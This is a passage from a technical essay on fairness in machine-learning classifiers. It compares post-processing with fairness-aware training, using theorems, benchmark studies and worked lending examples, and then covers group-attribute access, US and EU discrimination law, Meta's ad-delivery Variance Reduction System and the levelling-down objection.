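Fairness constraints and adversarial debiasing both change how a model learns. A theorem and a large experiment suggest that on many problems a developer can achieve an equally good trade-off between accuracy and fairness by training the most accurate model available and correcting its output afterwards. Ferrara, however, repeats the common view that methods that change how a model learns typically achieve the best trade-off.

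### When the score and the group are enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that a derived predictor can match the best possible rule under any oblivious criterion, provided it starts from the Bayes-optimal score. The proof has three premises:

- The criterion is oblivious, as demographic parity and equalized odds are. A demand that similar people get similar treatment isn't.
- The label is yes or no, and the score R is the true probability that Y = 1, given the features X and the group A.
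- The corrected rule may use the group and chance.

The derived rule replaces an applicant's features X with those of a random person who has the same score R and group A. This changes no selection rate, error rate or expected loss, because the outcome Y is independent of X once R and A are known.

This independence can fail for labels with more than two values. Two people with the same expected salary can face very different risks, so their features would still matter.

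Real scores are only approximations, so Hardt and colleagues also measured how much an imperfect score R̂ can cost. They used the conditional Kolmogorov distance from the optimal score R*,

d(R̂, R*) = max over a, y and t of |P(R̂ > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | A = a, Y = y)|.

People fall into four sets by group and label, and d is the largest difference, in any set and at any threshold, between the shares that the two scores select. For a loss between 0 and 1, the best equalized odds rule derived from R̂ has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the lowest possible. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

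The proof uses the groups' ROC curves. Replacing R* with R̂ moves each point on a curve by at most d along either axis. The two groups' points may move apart, but their hulls still share a point close to the original optimum. The constant is larger than necessary when the loss simply counts mistakes, because the hulls always share a point where each error rate is within d of its original value. A distance of 0.02 therefore adds at most two mistakes per 100 people, while the general bound allows 5.7.

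Nobody can calculate this distance for a real model, because it depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. Whether correction after training is enough depends on how good the scores are.

### Scores that have lost information

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly correction can fail when the model's output omits useful information. In the paper's example, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Group membership A matches Y with probability 1 − ε, and a single feature X matches Y with probability 1 − 2ε. The table uses ε = 0.1, so A matches Y 90% of the time and X matches Y 80% of the time.

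| Group A | Feature X | True probability that Y = 1 | Most accurate rule | Fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97.3% | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 69.2% | approve | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 30.8% | refuse | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 2.7% | refuse | refuse |

A classifier that only minimises mistakes approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, because A predicts the outcome better than X when the two disagree. Its output is then identical to A, so a derived predictor has only A as input. It can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring that input, which makes half of its decisions wrong. Yet approving everyone with X = 1 also satisfies equalized odds and is right 80% of the time.

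This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the classifier's decisions are not a Bayes-optimal score. Applying a threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 to the probabilities in the table approves exactly the people with X = 1, so a developer who had kept those probabilities could have recovered the fair rule.

The training loss determines whether the model keeps those probabilities. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, loses them, as counting mistakes does, because the best predictor under it outputs only yes or no. Squared error and other strictly convex losses preserve the probabilities.

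Even these losses don't help if limits on the model keep it from using X. Suppose a linear model may use only one feature. Ordinary training picks A, which is slightly more predictive, and gives everyone a score of 0.9 or 0.1 according to their group. Correction can again produce only a constant, with a squared error of 0.25. Training under equalized odds would pick X, with an error of 0.16. Woodworth and colleagues also prove a gap for linear models with a cap on the total size of their weights, a common safeguard against overfitting. They point out that some restriction is essential when learning from finite data.

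*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) states the general objection that post-processing can use only the information contained in the original model's predictions. How much this matters depends on the data. In the example, 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have Y = 1, and group membership predicts the label better than anything else. Real data are rarely so extreme. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so a model given only a person's sex would predict a low income for everybody. In a milder and more plausible case, a simple model relies on group membership and drops a feature that a fair rule would need.

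Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training has to take fairness into account, but their procedure also ends with a correction. It trains a classifier under an approximate equalized odds constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half to derive a randomized rule with a smaller gap between the groups' error rates. The constraint is approximate because exact equality on a sample is usually unattainable. With two repayers in the first group and three in the second, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. The rates match only if the classifier approves all the repayers or none. Woodworth and colleagues also prove that learning a fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally hard in general, so they propose a weaker criterion for practical use.

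### Unprocessing a fair model

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur in real data. They argue that two flaws had distorted earlier comparisons.

Comparing post-processing that removes the gap between groups entirely with training methods that leave some of it can mislead. In Cruz and Hardt's slides for a 2024 conference, a model has an accuracy of 80.1% and a gap of 44 points. Post-processing lowers its accuracy to 79.9% if a gap of five points is allowed, and to 77.6% if the gap must be zero. Suppose a training method reaches 79% with a gap of five points. It is 1.4 points more accurate than post-processing with no gap, but 0.9 points less accurate than post-processing with the same five-point gap.

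The other flaw is that the methods were often tested on different kinds of model. If one researcher adds a fairness constraint to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and another post-processes the output of a logistic regression, the constraint may look better simply because boosting predicts better.

Unprocessing deals with this second problem. It takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and sets the group thresholds to maximise accuracy, with no limit on the gap. For the example lender, unprocessing a demographic parity rule with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35 would move both back to 0.5. Researchers can then compare the result directly with an ordinary model. No choice of thresholds could restore accuracy lost because the fairness constraint had damaged the scores. But if the constraint had improved the scores, the unprocessed model would be more accurate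 than ordinary models, and post-processing could start from it.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt trained gradient boosting, random forest, neural network and logistic regression models, both on their own and combined with five fairness methods. Two of the methods alter the data, two are versions of the reductions approach, and one is a form of gradient boosting with a built-in constraint. Not every combination works, which left 20 setups, including the four models on their own. They trained 50 models of each setup with different settings, or 1,000 models per scenario.

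The 11 scenarios came from six datasets. Five are prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, each run once with four racial groups and once with two. The sixth is a medical survey of about 49,000 people.

In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then post-processed that model to a range of allowed gaps and compared it on test data with all the models as originally trained. It matched or beat them at every gap in every scenario, within 95% confidence intervals.

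The most accurate model was always a form of gradient boosting, but not always an ordinary one.

| Task, four racial groups | Records | Training behind the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | ordinary |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | ordinary |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | features altered to remove correlation with race |
| Employment | 2.3 million | features altered to remove correlation with race |
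| Change of address | 0.6 million | reductions approach, grid search |

In three of the five tasks, the winning scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. The study supports choosing thresholds last, but it doesn't show that fairness methods are useless before that step. Cruz and Hardt suggest that computing time may be one reason, since some fairness methods take much longer to train. The exponentiated gradient version of the reductions approach took at least about ten times as long as ordinary boosting. Finding the post-processing thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available.

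On the income data, the constrained and ordinary models barely overlapped in accuracy and fairness before unprocessing, but they did overlap afterward. This is good evidence that the constraints had mostly changed the decisions and had little effect on the quality of the scores.

Some scenarios were weak tests. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below ten points in four of the five census tasks, and below one point in two of them, so there was little to correct. Results from the medical survey had wide confidence intervals. The strongest results come from the four-group tasks, where the validation sets alone contained at least 100,000 people. A lender with a few thousand past customers could estimate its thresholds far less precisely.

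The study also covers only tabular data, where gradient boosting probably comes close to the Bayes-optimal score. Cruz and Hardt leave images and text to later work. They measured only gaps in error rates and did not test adversarial debiasing. Their post-processing requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

### The same classifier by three routes

If every method aims at the same optimal rule, a well-designed intervention at any stage should be able to reach it. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved this for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates.

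For each of these criteria, the most accurate fair rule approves people in group a whose score s exceeds some threshold Hₐ. A developer can reach this rule in three ways:

- after training, by applying the threshold Hₐ to the score;
- during training, by charging Hₐ for each wrong approval and 1 − Hₐ for each wrong refusal in group a;
- before training, by resampling group a so that people with Y = 1 count in proportion to 1 − Hₐ and people with Y = 0 in proportion to Hₐ.

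With either the new costs or the new data, approval is the better choice if s(1 − Hₐ) > (1 − s)Hₐ, which simplifies to s > Hₐ.

The lender's demographic parity thresholds of 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B show how correcting the data works. After resampling, the share of repayers at each score is as follows.

| Original score | Group A after resampling | Group B after resampling |
|---|---|---|
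| 0.8 | 68.3% | 88.1% |
| 0.6 | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| 0.2 | 11.9% | 31.7% |

An ordinary model trained on the new data, with a threshold of 0.5 for everybody, has the same effect as the group thresholds did. It refuses the people in group A who originally scored 0.6 and changes no other decision.

The equivalence assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent the true probabilities. When the model is more limited, the two methods can produce different classifiers. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the fair rule. After resampling for those thresholds, half of each group has Y = 1, so group membership no longer predicts the label. A model limited to one feature then uses X and learns the fair rule. Without resampling, the model discards X during training, so later correction cannot recover that rule.

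Zeng and colleagues compared the three routes in a simulation where they knew the optimal rule. With exact demographic parity as the target, the best possible accuracy was 72.7%, and all three routes reached 72.2%. They also trained small neural networks on real data, repeating each experiment 50 times. The table shows the average gap in selection rates on test data, in percentage points.

| Dataset and target gap | Resampled data | Group-specific costs | Group thresholds |
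|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Adult, 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Adult, 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| COMPAS, 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, 6 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| COMPAS, 12 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 11.6 |

The comparison included Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing, which Cruz and Hardt had left out. The method had a worse trade-off and never came close to exact parity. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but their adversary was a linear classifier, and a stronger one might have done better.

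They also proved that under these criteria each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Cruz and Hardt's slides show the same pattern for error rates, where closing the first 39 points of the gap lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and closing the last five lowered it by 2.3. A comparison that ignores small differences in the remaining gap can therefore be badly misleading.

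### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Post-processing has mostly done better in later tests on tabular data, with one apparent exception. Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty with post-processing on the Adult dataset. The equal opportunity gap was almost the same, at 2.3 points with the penalty and 2.1 with post-processing, but accuracy was 83.3% with the penalty and 80.3% with post-processing.

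This result is hard to accept as a general one. Liu and colleagues' ordinary network was 85.6% accurate and had an average equal opportunity gap of 8.4 points. A developer could close such a gap by changing some men's positive predictions to negative at random. That would add errors for at most 8.4% of high-earning men, who are 31% of all men, so overall accuracy would fall by less than three points. The reported fall is more than five points. Either the post-processing started from a weaker model or it enforced a stricter criterion, and both are flaws of the kind Cruz and Hardt described.

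In *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), group-specific thresholds on a logistic regression clearly beat a training method that searches for good trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity. The comparison used 100 possible thresholds for each group, but it covered only that one training method and one dataset, again Adult.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) examines a harder case, in which developers have only synthetic records generated under differential privacy. Post-processing was the most reliable intervention across datasets and privacy levels, and it generally reduced gaps between groups the most. Among post-processing methods, reject-option classification and equalized odds post-processing gave stable results, but results varied much more with the method that Pleiss and colleagues designed to preserve calibration.

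Images are a more serious test, because a network's probabilities may be much less accurate. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) compared methods for demographic parity on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and on Adult and COMPAS. They plotted each method's accuracy against its gap at several settings and calculated two areas. The first measures how much of the plot the method's best settings cover, so higher is better. The second grows when some settings give poor results, so lower is better. The table shows both, in that order.

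| Dataset | EPO, retrained for each setting | FairBiNN, retrained for each setting | Group thresholds on an ordinary model | Group thresholds on specially trained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.82 / 0.23 |
| UTKFace | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 0.26 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.86 / 0.10 |
| Adult | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.82 / 0.14 |

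On the first measure, at least one retrained method beat ordinary post-processing on every dataset except Adult. On the second, post-processing beat both retrained methods on every dataset. The first measure matters more to a developer who can train many models and has enough data to recognise the bad ones, discard them and keep the best. The second matters more to a developer who trains once and may have to change the allowed gap later, because every setting then needs to work.

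The last column shows Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, which trains a network's features to suit the later correction. They proved that a post-processed classifier's accuracy splits into two parts: its accuracy at exact parity, and the accuracy it regains as the allowed gap widens. The second part grows faster if many people's scores lie close to the thresholds for exact parity, so their training moves scores towards those thresholds while still rewarding accurate prediction. The method did better than ordinary post-processing on both measures and all four datasets, although the difference on Adult was tiny.

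These results weaken the claim that adding thresholds to any good model is enough, at least for images. The method in the last column still ends with group thresholds, so the results do not show that training should replace correction afterward. Sakata and Fukuchi compared the methods without unprocessing them, so better underlying scores could explain some of the retrained methods' advantage.

Combining a fairness penalty during training with post-processing does not reliably improve results. In experiments with more than two classes, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* trained models with a fairness penalty until the fairness gap fell below a chosen level, then post-processed them. The combination usually performed between the two methods used alone.

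When the data is tabular, fairness is measured by error rates and group membership is known, the best evidence favours training the most accurate model available and correcting it afterwards. For images, the answer depends on how well the network's scores capture the information a fair rule needs. Neither finding extends to a network whose hidden values feed several different decisions. Group thresholds leave those values unchanged, so each new decision that relies on them needs a separate correction.

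## Access to group membership and the law on using it

Group thresholds work only if the decision-maker knows each person's group when it makes the decision, and often it doesn't. US credit card companies aren't allowed to ask applicants about their race but must still show that their decisions don't discriminate, as Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) point out in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*.

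A rule is attribute-aware if it uses the protected attribute when applied, and attribute-blind otherwise. A blind rule can still be trained with group data, as is usual with fairness constraints and adversarial debiasing.

### The best attribute-blind rule

The derivation of the group thresholds needs only one change if the lender sees an applicant's features x but not their group. Let s(x) be the probability that someone with these features repays, and g(x) the probability that they belong to group 1. A person with features x then counts towards group 1 with probability g(x), so the selection rate in group 1 is E[f(X)g(X)]/p₁. With the same price λ on the gap in selection rates, the lender maximises

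E[f(X) · (2s(X) − 1 − λ(g(X)/p₁ − (1 − g(X))/p₀))],

which means approving an applicant if

s(x) > 1/2 + (λ/2) · (g(x)/p₁ − (1 − g(x))/p₀).

This threshold is the average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the probability that the applicant belongs to each group. If the features fully determine the group, g(x) is 0 or 1 and the rule is the same as the attribute-aware one. Zeng and colleagues also derive optimal rules for lenders that can't use the attribute when they decide.

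For equal opportunity, the lender needs the probability that a person with features x who repays belongs to group 1, which can differ from g(x).

Suppose the example lender can't see group membership but knows where people live. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city, and in group B, 80% live in the south. Among people with the same score, neither neighbourhood nor group is related to repayment.

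| Score and neighbourhood | Group A | Group B | Probability of group A | Decision under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, north | 400 | 40 | 91% | approve |
| 0.8, south | 100 | 160 | 38% | approve |
| 0.6, north | 240 | 60 | 80% | refuse |
| 0.6, south | 60 | 240 | 20% | approve |
| 0.2, north | 160 | 100 | 62% | refuse |
| 0.2, south | 40 | 400 | 9% | approve one in three |

Both groups now have a selection rate of 57.3%, so parity holds even though the lender never learns anyone's group. Accuracy is 66.6%, compared with 71% under the group thresholds and 74% with no correction.

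### Treating people by proxy

Some methods pursue demographic parity with a decision rule that doesn't use group membership as an input. The covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues is an example. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley call these methods "disparate learning processes" and argue that the resulting rules still treat people according to their group.

In one hiring example, a firm's past decisions depended only on work experience, and women had less of it on average. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had no bearing on the job. A model trained for parity without access to gender can't favor women directly, so it favors people with long hair. This helps men with long hair and hurts women with short hair.

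The lender's rule has the same effect. It refuses the 60 people in group B who score 0.6 and live in the north, because most people there belong to group A. Yet it approves a third of the people in group B who score 0.2 and live in the south. About 13 people in group A with a score of 0.2 also get loans because of their address. A rule with a separate threshold for each group would not approve someone while refusing a higher scorer in the same group.

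A lender that knows an applicant's group can ignore it, so the best attribute-aware rule is always at least as accurate as the best blind rule. The two are equally accurate if the other features completely reveal the group, but the blind rule then effectively treats people by group.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that deploying such a system changes people's incentives and may amplify the injustice it was meant to correct. In the hiring example, a woman with short hair could improve her chances by growing it, so the model would reward women for fitting a stereotype.

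Lipton and his co-authors conclude that using the attribute openly is better than using it covertly through proxies. Their conclusion is persuasive where a decision-maker has both options, but Beutel and colleagues, the Google developers whose classifier appeared earlier, did not. They had group data on too few users even to check combinations of groups, such as women of a particular race, so the realistic alternative to a blind correction was to leave the classifier uncorrected.

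### Guessing each person's group

Some organisations infer the missing attribute. In the United States, a common method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Suppose 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain postcode. The odds that someone with that surname in that postcode is Black are (0.4/0.6) × 3 = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. This calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race.

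Treating such a guess as a fact can undermine a correction. If the example lender assigns everyone in the north to group A and everyone in the south to group B, it classifies 80% of people correctly. It then measures selection rates of 74% and 56%, so the 30-point gap looks like 18 points. The lender can close the measured gap by refusing 180 of the 300 people in the north who score 0.6, chosen at random. The true selection rates are then 65.6% in group A and 46.4% in group B, a gap of 19 points, although the lender measures none.

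The optimal blind rule avoids this error by using the probability of membership instead of a yes-or-no guess, but it still depends on those probabilities being right. Errors can also make a gap look too large. If guessing race from surname and address misclassifies mainly the Black applicants who live in wealthy white neighbourhoods, and lenders approve most of these applicants, the measured approval rate for Black people will be too low.

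### Group data with deliberate noise

Another option is to ask people for their group in a way that protects each answer. Mozannar and colleagues use randomized response, in which each person's device reports the true group with a known probability and otherwise reports a different one. With two groups, the probability of a true report is

e^ε/(e^ε + 1),

where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1.39, 80% of the reports are true. The lender can't be certain of anyone's group, but it knows exactly how often the reports are wrong.

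Mozannar and colleagues prove that if a rule uses neither the true group nor the reported one, it satisfies demographic parity for the true groups exactly when it satisfies parity for the reported groups. The same holds for equalized odds and for equality of several other error rates. This is because the people who report A and the people who report B are different mixtures of the same two groups, so if selection rates differ between the true groups, they must also differ between the mixtures.

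This equivalence holds only for exact equality. With 80% true reports, a measured gap of three points corresponds to a true gap of five. The lender can correct for this, because it knows the error rate. If it measures selection rates of 74% and 56% in two equally large groups, the true rates a and b satisfy

0.8a + 0.2b = 74% and 0.2a + 0.8b = 56%,

which gives a = 80% and b = 50%.

The correction also magnifies sampling error, so the lender needs about 2.8 times as many people to estimate the gap as precisely as it could if every report were true. At ε = 0.1, where only 52.5% of reports are true, it needs about 400 times as many. Strong privacy is therefore practical only for organisations with very large datasets.

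Post-processing is riskier because it uses the reported group in the decision, so the equivalence no longer applies. Mozannar and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies equalized odds for the reported groups but not for the true ones. Their procedure adapts the two steps of Woodworth and colleagues, who train a model under a constraint and then correct the result. The training step uses the reported groups as they are, but the correction step calculates its constraints for the true groups by undoing the noise, as in the equations above. Mozannar and colleagues also show how to audit a model when only some of the people in the data have given their group.

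All of this relies on noise that is independent of people's features and outcomes. BISG's errors aren't independent of them because they depend on where people live, so the same equations can't be relied on to correct them.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

US discrimination law has two main concepts. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. Group thresholds can reduce a disparate impact, but they do so by treating people differently according to group.

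In the 1980s, public employment offices converted scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, the same technique as the early percentile method described above. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice by prohibiting employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, setting different cut-offs or otherwise changing the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as such a test, the ban covers both group thresholds and quantile averaging.

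The same act added disparate impact to the text of the employment statute. An employer whose practice has such an impact must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an effective alternative with less impact. The law therefore encourages employers to look for a less discriminatory test but forbids them to rescore their existing one.

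Training a blind model under a fairness constraint falls between these two rules. The developer uses group membership to design the test, and every applicant then faces the same test. The argument about hair length suggests this distinction can be slight. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court limited what an employer can do once it has seen the results. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

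The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex and other attributes in any part of a credit transaction, so a lender with separate thresholds for Black and white applicants would face an obvious claim of disparate treatment. The Act's implementing rule, Regulation B, also generally prohibits lenders from asking about race, except on mortgages, where they must collect it for monitoring.

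The federal government has been withdrawing its support for disparate impact liability since April 2025, when the president ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer cover disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funding.

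An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the employment provisions of 1991 remain in place, and workers can sue under them without the government's help. But the federal government now puts much less pressure on companies to close gaps between groups. Companies therefore have less legal reason to use group thresholds, while the legal risk of using them is unchanged because disparate treatment is still prohibited.

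### Sensitive data under EU law

In the European Union, the obstacle comes earlier, when the data is collected. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing a model's results by sex is legally easier than comparing them by ethnicity.

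Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception that allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers must restrict access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to extend this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them.

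The exception permits the use of data but does not authorise different treatment. EU directives prohibit direct discrimination by race or sex in employment and in access to goods and services, though they allow some positive action. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge women and men different premiums. A European lender may therefore be able to use data on ethnicity to measure a gap or train a blind model, but it would find separate thresholds for ethnic groups much harder to defend.

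### Meta's Variance Reduction System

A large system deployed by Meta shows how a company can correct group differences without giving the decision rule anyone's race or sex. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements, in what it called its first case challenging algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The parties settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

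The dispute concerned both advertisers' choices and Meta's own delivery of ads. Meta had already restricted how advertisers could target housing ads, and its developer guide, *Ads and Commerce*, describes similar limits, such as requiring housing ads to include all genders. But advertisers define only who may see an ad, and Meta's algorithms then choose which of those people see it. The government alleged that this second step introduced differences by sex and race.

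The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares two audiences for a housing ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting options and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the eligible people who were shown the housing ad. Meta weights each eligible person by the number of ads they saw in those 30 days, so frequent users count for more.

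For each ad, the variance is

½ Σ |group's share of the eligible audience's past impressions − group's share of the ad's impressions|,

where an impression is one display of an ad and the sum is over groups. If women account for 55% of the eligible audience's impressions but 70% of the ad's, the variance is 15%, because 15% of the impressions would have to move from women to men. The measure is a form of demographic parity, since it takes no account of who is looking for a home.

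Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with a version of BISG that adds noise for privacy. It assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability reaches 50%. The system uses these data only as totals for each ad.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain how the system then changes delivery in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Whenever a user can be shown an ad, Meta holds an auction in which each ad has a total value of

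bid × estimated probability that the user acts on the ad + quality score.

The VRS multiplies the housing ad's bid by a factor that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning. A machine learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest noisy measurement of variance and a numerical summary of the potential viewer, but not that person's sex or race. The decision is therefore attribute-blind and can shift delivery between groups only if the viewer's summary contains information related to group membership. Lipton and his co-authors' objection that a woman whose online behaviour resembles that of most men may be treated like those men also applies here.

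### Compliance and outside tests

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads with a variance of at most 10% or 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, checked the results every four months. The table shows the figures for January to April 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Measure | Ads with at least 300 impressions: target | Achieved | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: target | Achieved |
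|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met every target, but the margins for race were small. Guidehouse had only totals for each ad, so it tested Meta's calculations on artificial data. In those tests, the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off for assigning race, which Guidehouse considered reasonable and consistent with common practice. The privacy noise tended to raise the measured variance, so it was unlikely to have helped Meta pass.

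Imana and colleagues tested the VRS from outside by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf, hair care and insurance, and declared one ad in each pair as housing to switch on the VRS. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% in every ad without the VRS and below 10% in every ad with it. Differences by sex were mostly small even without it.

Part of this result follows from the method, because Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it by averaging the delivery of the ads that used the VRS. This makes those ads look close to the baseline. The change in delivery is better evidence. Without the VRS, 60–65% of the impressions of a hair product ad went to Black users. When the same ad was declared as housing, 43–44% did in all three repetitions.

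Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but the effect there was much weaker. The hair product ad still had a share of 55–60% when declared as either a job or a credit ad. Only one ad was tested, though the result was similar in three audiences.

On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the advertising budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than the VRS did, so the extra cost was an avoidable result of the settlement.

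Imana and colleagues also identified two gaps in the targets. First, variance is calculated from impressions rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Second, every ad counts equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't show that this happened, and they recommend that the reviewer check.

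### After the settlement's term

The settlement was due to last four years, and in January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight would continue through 27 June 2026. The agreement's requirements applied only during its term, so unless it was extended, it no longer required Meta to run the VRS, meet the targets or report its results after that date.

Some separate rules for housing advertisers appear to have survived. A copy of a Meta help page from late August 2026, recorded by the website ConductAtlas (2026), still offers advice on fixing rejected housing ads. The page doesn't show whether the VRS still adjusts delivery. Advertisers can't observe that directly because Meta has not reported the system's bid adjustments to them. Researchers could, however, repeat the paired tests and compare the results with those from before the term ended.

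## Who gains and who loses from a corrected output

A correction can close the gap between two groups without helping anyone, as the example lender's most accurate demographic parity rule does. To find out who benefited, an auditor therefore has to count the people who received a different decision.

| Rule | Loans lost in group A | Of these, would repay | Loans gained in group B | Of these, would repay | Accuracy |
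|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | – | 74% |
| Demographic parity, most accurate | 300 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| Demographic parity, raising group B | 0 | 0 | 300 | 60 | 65% |
| Demographic parity, total fixed at 1,300 loans | 150 | 90 | 150 | 30 | 68% |
| Equal opportunity | 168 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 72.3% |
| Equalized odds | 110 | 66 | 124 | 25 | 69.2% |

The two rules that cost the lender the least accuracy are also the two that give group B nothing.

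### The levelling-down objection

Levelling down is an old problem for egalitarianism, the view that inequality itself matters for justice. A society can become equal by making its better-off members worse off, even if no one else benefits. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) recount this objection in *Does the End Justify the Means?* and credit it to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods by default close gaps between groups by making predictions worse for the better-served group. One of their examples is cancer screening. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A developer can equalize the rates by making the model miss another 20 of every 100 cancers in the first group. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers usually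 ask for the most accurate model that closes the gap, and worsening good predictions is often easier than improving poor ones. Post-processing may offer no other option, because adjusting a finished score adds no information about the group that the model predicts badly.

Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that researchers don't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down. They propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints, which set a minimum that every group must reach. If the lender required a true positive rate of at least 85% in each group, it would leave group A alone and approve 170 of group B's applicants who score 0.2. Of these, 34 would repay, and accuracy would fall to 68.9%. Nobody would lose a loan, but true positive rates would still differ by 8.5 points, and the lender would take on 136 more defaults.

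One reply to the objection is that a refusal isn't always a loss. Weerts and colleagues assume in their lending example that a loan helps a person who repays it and harms a person who defaults. On that assumption, the most accurate parity rule takes a benefit from 180 people in group A and spares another 120 a default. Raising group B's selection rate to 80% helps 60 people and harms 240, so it may be worse for group B than no correction. This reply works for credit, but not for bail, where a defendant benefits from release whatever happens later.

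Another reply is that refusing people in one group can free up loans or jobs for people in the other. A lender with money for exactly 1,300 loans can reach parity only by moving 150 of them from group A to group B. A firm with a fixed number of jobs faces the same constraint. The objection then fails because somebody gains, although only 30 of the 150 new borrowers would repay.

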